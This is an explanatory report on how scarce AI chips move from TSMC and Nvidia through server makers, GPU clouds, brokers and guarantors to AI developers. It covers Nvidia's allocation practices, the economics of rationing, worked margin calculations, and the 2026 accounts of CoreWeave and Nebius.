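# How scarce AI chips are allocated through intermediaries, and what the intermediaries earn

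## How AI chips reach the companies that train models

An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models. The dominant seller is Nvidia, an American company that designs its chips and pays others to manufacture them. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators wired together in a building with enough electricity and cooling. Many AI developers rent this capacity from a cloud company rather than buying everything themselves. The cloud company usually gets its machines from a server maker, which buys the chips from Nvidia.

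Demand for AI chips has exceeded supply for years, so the chip maker decides how many each buyer gets and when. This decision is called allocation, and willingness to pay does not settle it. Any company between the chip maker and the developer is an intermediary, and each one keeps part of what the developer pays.

### From the factory to the developer

Money moves in the opposite direction to the chip. The developer pays the cloud company rent for computing time. The cloud company uses that rent to pay for its servers, building, electricity and loans. The server maker pays Nvidia, and Nvidia pays the factories.

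The first of those factories belongs to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms. Its customers include Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Apple, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), so rival accelerators compete for the same production lines. TSMC therefore divides its production among these companies before Nvidia divides its chips among its own customers. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* puts TSMC's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $46.7 billion and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, at 66.4%.

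An AI processor needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory, which takes about three times as much factory capacity per unit of storage as ordinary memory. TSMC or a specialist firm then mounts the processor and memory on one base, a step called advanced packaging. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia secured roughly half of the 2026 output of CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process, leaving the makers of all other complex accelerators to compete for the rest. Nvidia keeps its access to memory and packaging by committing to purchases far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory contracts.

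Nvidia's gross margin is higher than TSMC's. For the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% on revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the revenue of a year earlier. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of that. Out of every $100 that customers paid, about $25 covered the cost of the goods, and $67 was left as operating profit after research and overheads. The company expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the following quarter. Tom's Hardware attributes the fall to higher component costs, which Nvidia is absorbing on orders whose prices it had already agreed.

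Nvidia increasingly sells its chips as parts of a whole cabinet of equipment. Its annual report describes one such design, the Blackwell platform, which joins 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator Nvidia makes) and 36 ordinary processors in one liquid-cooled system. Server makers, many of them Taiwanese, buy the parts, build the systems and sell them on. In its quarterly report of August 2026, Nvidia (2026) separates direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy through the direct ones. AI developers and cloud companies appear in both groups. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan accounted for $27.0 billion of that quarter's $96.2 billion in revenue. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026 estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe.

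The next owner is usually a cloud company. Hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's latest quarterly sales. Specialised AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. These figures don't reliably show who uses the chips, because hyperscalers also rent capacity from the specialised clouds.

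Nvidia designates some cloud companies as Nvidia Cloud Partners. According to Mondaq, a publisher of law firms' briefings, partners must install the chips in approved environments and in return get priority access to scarce supply and new releases. Mondaq also says a small developer may do better going through a partner than alone, because the partner pools many customers' needs into large, regular orders, which makes it a more attractive buyer.

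A cloud company also needs a building with a power connection. It can construct one or rent space from a data-centre owner, who charges for power capacity and floor space regardless of how much the chips inside earn. Nvidia's filing includes leases of fifteen or twenty years, but the most common contract for renting out the chips lasts five, so someone has to bear the risk that the customer will leave before the lease ends.

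*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) describes a circular problem in assembling the customer, financing and data-centre space that a cloud company needs. Lenders want a signed customer before they lend. Customers want proof that the cloud company can pay the deposits on its equipment, but shareholders will not put up that money until a customer and lenders are in place. The data-centre owner also wants to see a customer and a loan. A company that has already secured these commitments can charge for having them in place, as well as for computing time.

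The developer is the last company in the chain. Poolside, a start-up that builds software-writing AI, announced in October 2025 that it would use more than 40,000 Nvidia GPUs in a Texas data centre run by CoreWeave, a specialised cloud company. Mint reports that Nvidia was one of CoreWeave's largest outside shareholders and had also offered to invest up to $1 billion in Poolside. Large contracts like this are generally take-or-pay, meaning that the developer owes the rent whether or not it uses the machines, and some also require payment in advance. By mid-2026 a few clouds still offered one-year rentals, but some of those asked for the entire contract value before the start, so the customer was paying for hardware that the cloud company would own.

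### Four kinds of intermediary

The companies in the middle do different work and take different risks, so their margins need separate reading.

A GPU cloud, or neocloud, such as CoreWeave buys or leases AI chips and rents them out. It earns the difference between the rent and the full cost of owning and running the chips, and it loses money if rents fall or the chips sit idle while it still has debts to repay. Lenders typically finance 70–80% of the hardware's value, which magnifies shareholders' gains and losses.

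A server reseller buys components or finished systems and sells them at a higher price. Its money is at risk for weeks or months. Once the buyer has paid, the buyer bears the loss if rental prices fall. A reseller with a good allocation of chips can still charge more for fast delivery, since a server available now is worth more than the same server next year.

Brokers find buyers for machines or computing time that someone else owns, and they earn a commission or the difference between the buying and selling prices. Because they tie up almost no capital, even a small percentage of the sale price can be a high return on that capital, so the percentage can't be meaningfully compared with a GPU cloud's gross margin.

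The guarantor is the least visible of the four, because it may handle neither chips nor computing time. It promises to pay if a borrower or tenant does not, so the lender looks more at the guarantor's credit than the borrower's. Nishball and colleagues compared CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, which yielded about 10% in mid-2026, with a 5.9% fixed-rate loan supported by Meta's credit. The difference is about $41 million a year on each billion dollars borrowed. For their guarantees, guarantors can receive a fee, a share of revenue or a commitment to use their products. Nvidia has become one of the largest guarantors.

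One company can play several of these roles at once. As a customer for CoreWeave's computing power, Meta was also lending CoreWeave its credit, and Nvidia sells chips to cloud companies in which it owns shares.

### The tightest constraint, from 2025 to late 2026

An allocation of AI chips is worth most when chips are the main shortage, which they have not always been. Nishball and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, say the main shortage was data-centre capacity in 2025, chip production by early 2026 and financing by the middle of that year. SemiAnalysis sells price data and advice to lenders, so it has a commercial interest in the claim about financing. Evidence from other sources mostly supports this sequence, with one large qualification.

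The main constraint's shift from buildings to chips was visible in January 2026, when C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts that he had asked the cloud companies about electricity. They told him they had planned their power supply five or six years earlier. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes his remarks, which included the words "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Buildings were still hard to get, however. Nvidia's August filing still describes expanding land and power as a complex process that takes several years. In September the cloud company Oracle gave formal notice that it might postpone payments if a large data centre in New Mexico ran late, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

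The supply of chips was limited by capacity on N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre production process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) found that all the main accelerator families were moving to N3 in the same year, while TSMC lacked the factory space to install more machines. It estimated that AI products would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, largely by displacing phone chips. Giving AI companies a quarter of the phone makers' N3 wafers for 2026 would allow about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to be made, if enough memory were also available. The shortage of packaging capacity, which had been the worst shortage of the two previous years, was easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

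The shortage continued after the next chip arrived. In October 2026, TSMC's Wei said the gap between supply and demand for AI chips was still large (UDN, *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產*, 2026). A month later, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said demand still exceeded what the company could supply.

Meanwhile, borrowing became harder and more expensive. *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that worldwide issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A few very large deals can swing monthly totals, so this fall probably exaggerates the change. Issuance of US securities backed by data centres, a narrower measure, was 19.9% lower over three months than in the same months of 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. Infobae reports that yields on the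 best-rated data-centre bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to about 7% in November, and that at least 18 riskier financings carried yields of 10% or more. Yields on some CoreWeave bonds reached about 15% in October, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay đầu tư hạ tầng*.

Lenders' reasons stem partly from the other two shortages. Some fear that a tenant could back out if its building is finished late. Others cannot judge how fast the chips lose value. The head of the investment firm Ares said that he did not know how to assess this, and he stayed out of chip loans. Even a strong guarantor was no longer always enough to reassure lenders. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* reports that lenders hesitated in November over deals backed by Google or the AI developer Anthropic.

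Financing constrained some buyers much more than others. Hyperscalers had issued $296 billion of bonds by November, more than Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year. They paid somewhat higher interest but could still borrow, so chips were plausibly the tighter limit for them. A young GPU cloud could be promised chips by Nvidia and fail to raise the money to take delivery. From mid-2026, the value of an allocation therefore depended more on the buyer's credit.

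### The units, with an invented example

Rental prices are usually quoted per GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. They depend heavily on the length of the contract. In a worked example for Nvidia's GB300 system, Nishball and colleagues use $6.75 for the first year of one-year rentals and about $4.00 when the price is fixed for six years.

Suppose a GPU cloud has 10,000 chips, rents them at $3.00 per GPU-hour and has a full cost of $2.00 per GPU-hour. If every chip is rented for all 8,760 hours of the year, revenue is $262.8 million and costs are $175.2 million, leaving a surplus of $87.6 million. Most of the costs continue when a chip is idle. If customers rent only 80% of the hours and costs do not fall at all, the surplus shrinks to $35.0 million, and at two-thirds it is zero.

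On these figures the margin is 33%. But companies differ on whether they subtract depreciation, the equipment's yearly loss in value, when they calculate gross margin. If $1.20 of the $2.00 is depreciation and the company leaves it out, it reports a gross margin of 73%.

Scarcity rent is the part of profit above what was needed to bring a supplier into the business, earned because supply cannot meet demand. If the $2.00 already includes the return that investors required, the whole $87.6 million is scarcity rent. If investors would have stayed away at any price below $2.50, only 50 cents an hour is scarcity rent, or $43.8 million a year. Much of the dispute over these margins is about how to calculate that minimum price.

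Big contracts often state the total value, the term and the amount of electrical power, but not the number of chips. Dividing the value by the years and by the megawatts gives a price per megawatt-year. If the 10,000 chips need 20 megawatts and a developer rents them all for five years, the contract is worth $1.31 billion, or $13.1 million per megawatt-year. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts the capital cost of GB300 systems at $37.4 million per megawatt. Prices per megawatt-year can be hard to compare because the megawatts can cover only the computing equipment or the whole site with its cooling. If the site in the example draws 26 megawatts, the same contract is worth $10.1 million per megawatt-year.

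## Why chip makers choose their buyers, and how to read the resulting margin

Nvidia sets a price for its chips and then decides who may buy at that price. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports that Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, has always closely watched that decision. He has publicly explained his allocation rule more than once, but some of his customers describe something different.

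### The stated rule and the buyers' accounts

Huang gave his fullest explanation in April 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres both take a long time to build. The customer then has to place a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders on a first-come, first-served basis. If a buyer's data centre is unfinished or missing a component, Nvidia may serve another customer first to keep its own output moving. Nvidia keeps to its quoted price even if demand jumps. When Patel asked why the chips didn't go to the highest bidder, Huang said that Nvidia never did that and that it was bad business practice.

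The exception for unfinished buildings gives Nvidia a lot of discretion, because Nvidia judges which buyers are ready. A buyer with electricity and an empty data hall can get chips before one who ordered months earlier. Forecasting also gives the company discretion, since a start-up missing from Nvidia's plans is presumably behind before it places an order.

Huang had made a similar case for even-handedness in February 2024, when he told investors that the cloud companies, then 40% of Nvidia's data-centre business, knew what was coming, when, and how much of it they would get. Nvidia needed them to believe this because, according to Fortune (2024), customers who suspect favouritism order more than they need or look to rivals such as AMD. Excess orders are dangerous for Nvidia because it buys memory and factory capacity long in advance, and may commit to parts for chips its customers don't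 need.

In October 2026 Huang spoke to the heads of GPU clouds at an Nvidia conference in Berlin. According to *Nvidia’s Days as an Open Checkbook for the AI Economy Are Numbered*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, attendees said he told the group they would need upfront payments from their own customers if they wanted allocations. He complained that the clouds were charging too little and that Elon Musk was renting out Nvidia chips at better rates. Two executives who heard the talk, and a third who was briefed soon afterwards, recalled him saying he could give all the capacity to Musk.

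Huang also told a story about a soup seller in Japan, which Infobae's *Nvidia negociaba financiación multimillonaria para clientes que no podían pagar sus chips* (2026) retells. The seller had a long queue and refused Huang a second bowl because there was not enough for everyone. Huang said such a seller keeps his prices high and does not use up his stock on one or two customers. Business Today's *Nvidia interim CEO Colette Kress challenged Jensen Huang’s AI financing bets* reports his accompanying advice to serve a varied group of customers instead of concentrating capacity among a few.

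A buyer's place now seems to depend on what it charges, whom it serves and how early its customers pay, which doesn't fit a plain queue. Both accounts could still be partly true if order dates govern deliveries among established buyers and Huang's judgement decides who becomes one. Two other sources also suggest that order dates alone don't decide who gets chips. Mondaq says Nvidia's cloud partners get priority access, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thought the April explanation disingenuous even though he owned Nvidia shares and so had no financial interest in discrediting it.

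Some buyers may also repay Nvidia outside the chip sale. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00–3.30 per gigabit of its next high-bandwidth memory in 2027, while AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google would pay $3.70–4.10. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reports that SemiAnalysis's analysts believe Nvidia gives SK Hynix's parent group preferential access to GPUs as part of an informal arrangement. But Nvidia's enormous orders could explain much of the discount without such an arrangement.

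Nvidia's rules for giving financial support seem to have been even less settled. It announced a programme of credit guarantees for GPU clouds in early July 2026. In August, finance chief Colette Kress was still asking how to choose the deals, value the guarantees and calculate the return, according to Infobae's source. Huang then asked his staff for a method that would count the chip sales each guarantee would generate. The alleged personal access of Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian cloud company, also raises the question of how settled Nvidia's rules for allocating chips were.

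Investors also link the GPU clouds' prospects to Huang himself. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds* reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN rose by 20–24% on the day Huang returned. But Nvidia's shares rose 32%, so the rally may have had little to do with allocation.

### What a seller can gain by rationing

A market-clearing price is one at which customers want exactly as much as there is for sale. Suppose Nvidia has 100,000 chips and the market-clearing price is $65,000 each. If Nvidia charges $50,000, customers want more chips than it has, and each buyer it chooses gets a chip worth $15,000 more than the buyer paid. Across all 100,000 chips, those buyers gain $1.5 billion.

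Nobody can observe the market-clearing price directly. The investment writer Joel South (2026), in *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, says it is almost certainly above Nvidia's list price when chips have sold out. Rental prices are better evidence. In November 2026 Kress said that rental rates for Nvidia's B300 chip had risen more than 60% since its introduction, and that customers renewing multiyear rentals of the older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. Nvidia's gross margin fell 0.2 percentage points over the latest quarter, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). At least part of the increase in the chips' value therefore went to companies that already owned them.

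Economists have several explanations for why a seller would allow this. Carlton (1991) argued in *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* that price is only one way of getting goods to the buyers who value them most. Where prices are slow or costly to adjust, a seller can use what it knows about its customers to do some of the sorting itself. Huang's readiness test is an example, since a chip delivered this year is of little use in a building that gets its electricity next year. But an auction would also discourage unready buyers, because they would be paying for idle machines. Nvidia's knowledge therefore helps mainly when a bidder is too optimistic about its construction schedule, or wants the chips partly to keep them from a competitor.

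*An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 1993; published in the RAND Journal of Economics in 2000) examines a different problem, in which some customers must spend money they cannot recover before they can use the product. If the seller charges the market-clearing price whenever supplies are short, those customers may never earn the money back, so they won't invest. A lower fixed price with some rationing leaves them enough profit to take part, and it can earn the seller more than prices that clear the market every time.

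An invented example shows how a chip maker can earn more by not selling to the highest bidder. The chip maker has one batch of chips in a bad year and two in a good year, and good and bad years are equally common. A hyperscaler values a batch at $104 million. A GPU cloud values it at $100 million but must also commit in advance to spending $10 million a year on a building. If the highest bidder gets the only batch in bad years, the hyperscaler buys it for up to $104 million. The GPU cloud must then recover two years of building costs in each good year, so it can stay in business only if a batch costs $80 million or less in good years. The chip maker averages at most $132 million a year. If it instead charges $90 million a batch every year and sells the scarce batch to the GPU cloud, it averages $135 million. Without the GPU cloud, it would have only one customer and average at most $104 million.

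This result depends on the seller's freedom to pick the buyer. If the chip maker chose buyers by lottery in bad years, it would have to cut the fixed price to about $87 million to keep the GPU cloud in business, and it would average only $130 million. Paying for the building outright and selling chips at the highest price each year would do better than either policy, at $142 million. So a chip maker that can support a customer directly has less reason to do so by underpricing its chips. Nvidia's guarantees are a form of direct support, although they cost it nothing unless the customer fails.

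Joseph Spengler's *Vertical Integration and Antitrust Policy* (1950) describes what happens when successive companies in a supply chain each add a mark-up. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to make, and developers would pay for the use of 40,000 chips at $60,000 each but only 20,000 chips at $80,000, with demand falling steadily as the price rises. Ignoring running costs, a single company that made the chips and rented them out would charge $60,000 and earn $1.6 billion. If a chip maker and a cloud company each have a monopoly, the chip maker charges the cloud company $60,000, the cloud company adds $20,000, and developers rent only 20,000 chips at $80,000 each. The two companies' combined profit is $1.2 billion.

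But in a shortage where factories can make only 20,000 chips, developers pay $80,000 no matter how many companies are in the chain, and the mark-ups only determine how those companies split the money. A GPU cloud's high margin therefore doesn't necessarily make computing power more expensive. Once more chips are available, its margin does raise the price, and Nvidia then gains from having many cloud companies compete with each other.

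### Nvidia's motives

Huang's explanation is goodwill. He told Patel that he wanted customers to be able to depend on Nvidia without second-guessing a quoted price. That reliability has commercial value when a customer is planning a building that costs billions, a situation close to the one Gilbert and Klemperer analysed. Nvidia has also absorbed higher component costs on orders it had already agreed, rather than raise its prices. But the Berlin talk suggests that the other terms can change. If a buyer must collect deposits from its customers, take on a wider range of tenants and perhaps share revenue with Nvidia, it gives up more than the list price to get the chips.

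The motive with the most evidence is to spread sales beyond the hyperscalers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all design chips that compete with Nvidia's. Huang told his finance team in August 2026 that the large clouds were planning to use other chips and depend less on Nvidia. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI startups to loosen Big Tech's grip*, Nvidia has responded by promising young cloud companies that it will rent the GPUs they cannot rent to customers, in return for a share of their revenue. Nishball and colleagues list a broader base of buyers among the programme's objectives.

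GPU clouds are also cheaper middlemen. In *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, Clark Tang says hyperscalers expect an operating margin of 35–40%, while GPU clouds accept about 20%. Tang is a partner at the investment firm Altimeter and may hold shares in the companies he discusses, so CoreWeave's and Nebius's accounts are a better source for the 20% figure. If that figure is roughly right, Spengler's analysis suggests why Nvidia would favor GPU clouds. When a cloud company takes a smaller margin, Nvidia can take a larger one, or developers can buy more computing.

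Nvidia has committed money to broadening its market, though less than its headline totals suggest. Observer reports that in October 2026 it had $32 billion of agreements that depended on GPU clouds finding finance and getting their equipment running. Its guarantees came to as much as $118 billion, but up to $105 billion of that supported a single campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space. That support helps one very large developer and does little to broaden the market.

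Keeping buyers loyal is harder to document. In September 2025 sources told The Information that Amazon and Google warned Huang before announcing anything about their own chips, because they didn't want to surprise someone who effectively controlled their supply. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing information* interprets this as deference from customers afraid of being cut off. It could also be ordinary courtesy between companies that do a lot of business together. Both companies kept developing their chips, so any fear had a limited effect. Several competition inquiries have examined Nvidia's power over its customers.

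A chip maker can also win a customer's loyalty through early support, which can bring in sales for years. Huang regrets that Nvidia did not invest in the AI developer Anthropic when Google and Amazon did. They put in billions, and Anthropic used their chips in return. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had done a lot of work to adapt to those chips by the time Nvidia was ready to invest, which made it harder to win back. Scarcity also helps Nvidia. At a March 2026 conference, reported in PC Gamer's *'I think the fact that everything is scarce is fantastic for us'*, Huang argued that a customer short of land and power will not fill a building with an untested chip just to try it.

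Some critics suspect that Nvidia created the shortage deliberately. Victor Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose to Boost Profits*, repeats speculation that Nvidia kept prices high as unsold parts piled up. In August Huang reportedly described the wafers and memory that Nvidia had promised to buy as arriving like an avalanche, which seems inconsistent with a shortage. But he was talking about future purchases and customers who might leave, and there could be an excess in 2027 after a shortage in 2026. Rental prices also count against the suspicion. A seller can make chips seem scarce by holding back stock, but developers renewing contracts on old chips would not double their payments if spare machines were easy to find.

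### From a rental price to a margin

A margin means little until all the costs are in it, including the cost of the money tied up in the chips. The cost of one GPU-hour that the owner actually sells is

hourly cost = (K × r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n) + O) / (8,760 × u)

K is the purchase price of one chip, including its share of the server and network. The cost of capital, r, is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders together require. n is the number of years the chip earns money, O is its yearly running cost, including electricity and space, and u is the share of the year's 8,760 hours that customers pay for. The fraction after K turns the purchase price into equal yearly payments that repay it with interest over n years, like mortgage payments.

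Suppose a chip costs $50,000, the cost of capital is 10%, running costs are $5,256 a year (60 cents for every hour of the year), and the owner sells 90% of the chip's hours. If the chip works for five years, the yearly payment is about $13,190. Adding the running costs gives $18,446, and dividing by the 7,884 hours sold gives a cost of $2.34 an hour. If the chip works for only three years, the yearly payment is about $20,106 and the cost is $3.22 an hour. At a rental price of $3.50 an hour, the owner is left with $1.16 an hour if the chip lasts five years and $0.28 if it lasts three.

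Nobody yet knows how long chips bought in 2026 will remain useful, and most of the profit in this example depends on the lifetime assumed. A buyer could have paid about $84,700 for the chip and still broken even with five years of use, or about $55,600 with three. At Nvidia's $50,000 price, the buyer would have gained about $34,700 over five years or $5,600 over three, so the value of an allocation also depends on the chip's lifetime.

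The other inputs can change a conclusion too, above all the share of hours sold:

| Change to the five-year example | Hourly cost | Left from $3.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.34 | $1.16 |
| Cost of capital 6% | $2.17 | $1.33 |
| Cost of capital 15% | $2.56 | $0.94 |
| 60% of hours sold | $3.51 | −$0.01 |
| Resale for $10,000 after five years | $2.13 | $1.37 |

The formula assumes a constant rental price, which fits a five-year contract better than a series of short ones. If the price starts at $3.50 and falls 15% a year, it is worth the same to the owner as a constant price of about $2.68. The surplus then shrinks from $1.16 to $0.34, so a chip with a high first-year margin may barely pay for itself.

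Returns on shareholders' money are an even less reliable guide. If customers' advance payments cover the full price of the machines, as Nishball and colleagues say they can, shareholders put in no cash and their percentage return is infinite, whatever the chips earn per hour. The formula avoids this problem because it applies r to the whole purchase price, whoever provides the money.

### What could explain a high margin

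Suppose a GPU cloud still has a dollar an hour left over after this accounting. The obvious explanation is scarcity. When chips are short, everyone who owns the same model should earn more at the same time, including those who bought it years earlier. The Hopper renewals seem to fit this pattern. The owners bought those chips under the old rental rates, so the extra income cannot have been necessary to get those machines built. An investor might reply that the hope of such good years was part of the reason for buying.

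A shortage of chips does not guarantee that this income will last. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes some goods very cheap. In one of the two roles it compares, computing power is one ingredient among others, and output is X = A × K^η × Z^(1−η), where A is productivity, K is a fixed stock of computing power, Z is the other resources used, and η is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that people want only a fixed amount of output. As productivity rises, producers need less Z to make it. Under competition, the owners of computing power receive η/(1−η) times the value of Z, so their income falls with it. If η is one half, a tenfold rise in productivity cuts that income to a hundredth.

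Computing power could also limit how much can be produced at any time. Customers who want more than that limit then bid the price above the cost of production, and the owners of the capacity collect the difference on every unit. This income lasts as long as the limit binds. In Song's simulations, which use arbitrary units and no market data, the income from computing power falls from 64.28 to nearly zero when computing power is an ingredient, and rises from 445.50 to 606.53 when it is a binding limit.

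The market in late 2026 resembled the binding limit. Kress said that the price of tokens, the units in which AI services meter their use, had fallen nearly 60% since May. If customers had wanted only a fixed amount, cheaper tokens should have reduced the value of the chips that produce them. Instead, both usage and rental rates rose. Song's model assumes competitive pricing, though, and Nvidia has far more control over supply than any seller in it. For the individual cases, the model is useful as a guide to what to check: whether the chips are fully used, whether customers are waiting, and whether the margin falls when more machines arrive.

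The same margin could be payment for risk. A GPU cloud that rents out chips by the year can't be sure customers will return at a good price, and its investors expect to be paid for that risk. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a project that rents out GB300 chips on one-year contracts returns 40.7% a year without a guarantee. With Nvidia's guarantee it returns 25.4%, because Nvidia takes part of the revenue. If too few customers come and Nvidia has to rent the chips at the guaranteed price, the return is zero or slightly negative. The difference between 40.7% and 25.4% is roughly what the cloud company pays for protection, although part of it buys access to loans the company could not otherwise get. Contract terms help show whether risk explains a margin. An owner with a five-year take-or-pay contract from a strong customer has little price risk left, so a high margin there needs another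 explanation.

Cheaper credit can give one GPU cloud a higher margin than another even when both pay the same for chips and charge the same rent. Nishball and colleagues calculate that raising a GPU cloud's borrowing cost from 5.62% to 10% cuts its pre-tax margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. A company with a strong guarantor can therefore keep about nine percentage points more than a competitor with the same chips and service. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in October that GPU clouds had plenty of customers but lacked working capital, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Wants AI Chips To Be A ‘Financeable Asset’*. He had an interest in saying so because Nvidia was selling to them, but the lenders' behaviour supports his claim.

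That advantage depends heavily on who will guarantee how much. Huang said in August that Nvidia's support would stop at 25% of a project's cost, and lenders have since been asking for more, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia*. When a company's margin comes from credit, it is useful to compare that margin with the fee or revenue share its guarantor receives. If the guarantor charges nearly the full difference in interest, the company keeps very little.

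GPU clouds prefer to attribute their margin to service. Wiring thousands of chips together so that they work for months without a costly failure takes skill, and Tang says AI developers began to prefer the specialised clouds because the hyperscalers were slow and their systems made the chips underperform. But quality varies widely. Patrick Wendell, co-founder of the software company Databricks, said he had found only one GPU cloud whose separation of customers' workloads looked strong enough to consider, and that some leading ones lacked a basic understanding of it. In a severe shortage, even careless operators fill their machines. But if service explained most of the margin, careful operators should charge clearly more than careless ones for the same chip on the same terms.

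Legal barriers can separate two groups of customers who want the same chip. American export controls restrict which chips Nvidia may sell to Chinese companies, but those companies can rent chips in other countries. Schneider, Patel and Nanos, in *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*, discuss such rentals as a way for companies outside China to earn the margin while keeping the power to switch off the service. Chinese tenants may pay more because they have fewer alternatives, but the owner could lose their business if the law changes. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would treat remote access to controlled chips as an export, and by November the Senate had not scheduled a vote. Part of any extra rent from a Chinese tenant is therefore payment for that risk. The best way to measure the rest would be to compare what Chinese and other tenants pay for the same chips, in the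 same country and for the same number of years.

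## CoreWeave and Nebius: what the accounts of two GPU clouds show

CoreWeave and Nebius are listed on Nasdaq, so they have to publish quarterly accounts. They have had good access to Nvidia's chips throughout the shortage, and both lost money in the third quarter of 2026.

### How the two companies got their chips

CoreWeave started in 2017 as a miner of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people to run GPUs. Its founders began renting GPUs to visual-effects studios and AI researchers, and were already buying Nvidia's data-centre chips when Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. Nvidia invested $100 million in CoreWeave in April 2023, when demand for its H100 chip exceeded supply, and CoreWeave became one of the first clouds to offer that chip. It still gets new Nvidia chips early. CoreWeave (2026) says in its second-quarter results, published in August, that it completed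 the industry's first installation and testing of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system.

Nvidia is also a shareholder. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each in the first quarter of 2026, and CoreWeave's cash-flow statement shows about $2.0 billion from private share sales in that quarter. By November 11 the shares had fallen to $58.41, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026), so that purchase had lost a third of its value. At that price CoreWeave was worth $31.6 billion, and Nvidia's stake of less than 10% was worth at most $3.2 billion. CoreWeave spent $14.5 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter alone, which suggests that Nvidia has much more to gain from selling it chips than from owning its shares.

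In 2025 Nvidia also became a large customer, signing a contract worth about $6 billion for capacity that CoreWeave could take back when other customers wanted it. MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog* quotes finance chief Nitin Agrawal as saying that CoreWeave has since taken back all of the capacity. The contract therefore worked mainly as insurance against weak demand. Unlike some smaller clouds, CoreWeave has no Nvidia guarantee for its data-centre leases, though Agrawal said he would consider one on the right terms.

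Nebius was formerly Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent of Russia's largest search engine. It sold its Russian businesses in 2024, kept a data centre in Finland and turned to renting out GPUs. Nvidia took part in a $700 million sale of Nebius shares that December and owned 9.3% of the company by November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nebius eleva un 12% el beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026).

### CoreWeave's accounts, line by line

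CoreWeave (2026) reported an operating profit in the third quarter, after an operating loss in the second, but its net loss grew. All figures below are in millions of dollars.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,575 | 3,661 |
| Operating costs without depreciation | 1,231 | about 1,570 |
| Depreciation | 1,393 | about 1,890 |
| Operating result | −49 | 207 |
| Net interest | 640 | 846 |
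| Other items and tax | +63 | −70 |
| Net result | −626 | −709 |

The third-quarter depreciation figure is an estimate based on the difference between two of the company's adjusted profit measures. The same method reproduces the second-quarter figure almost exactly.

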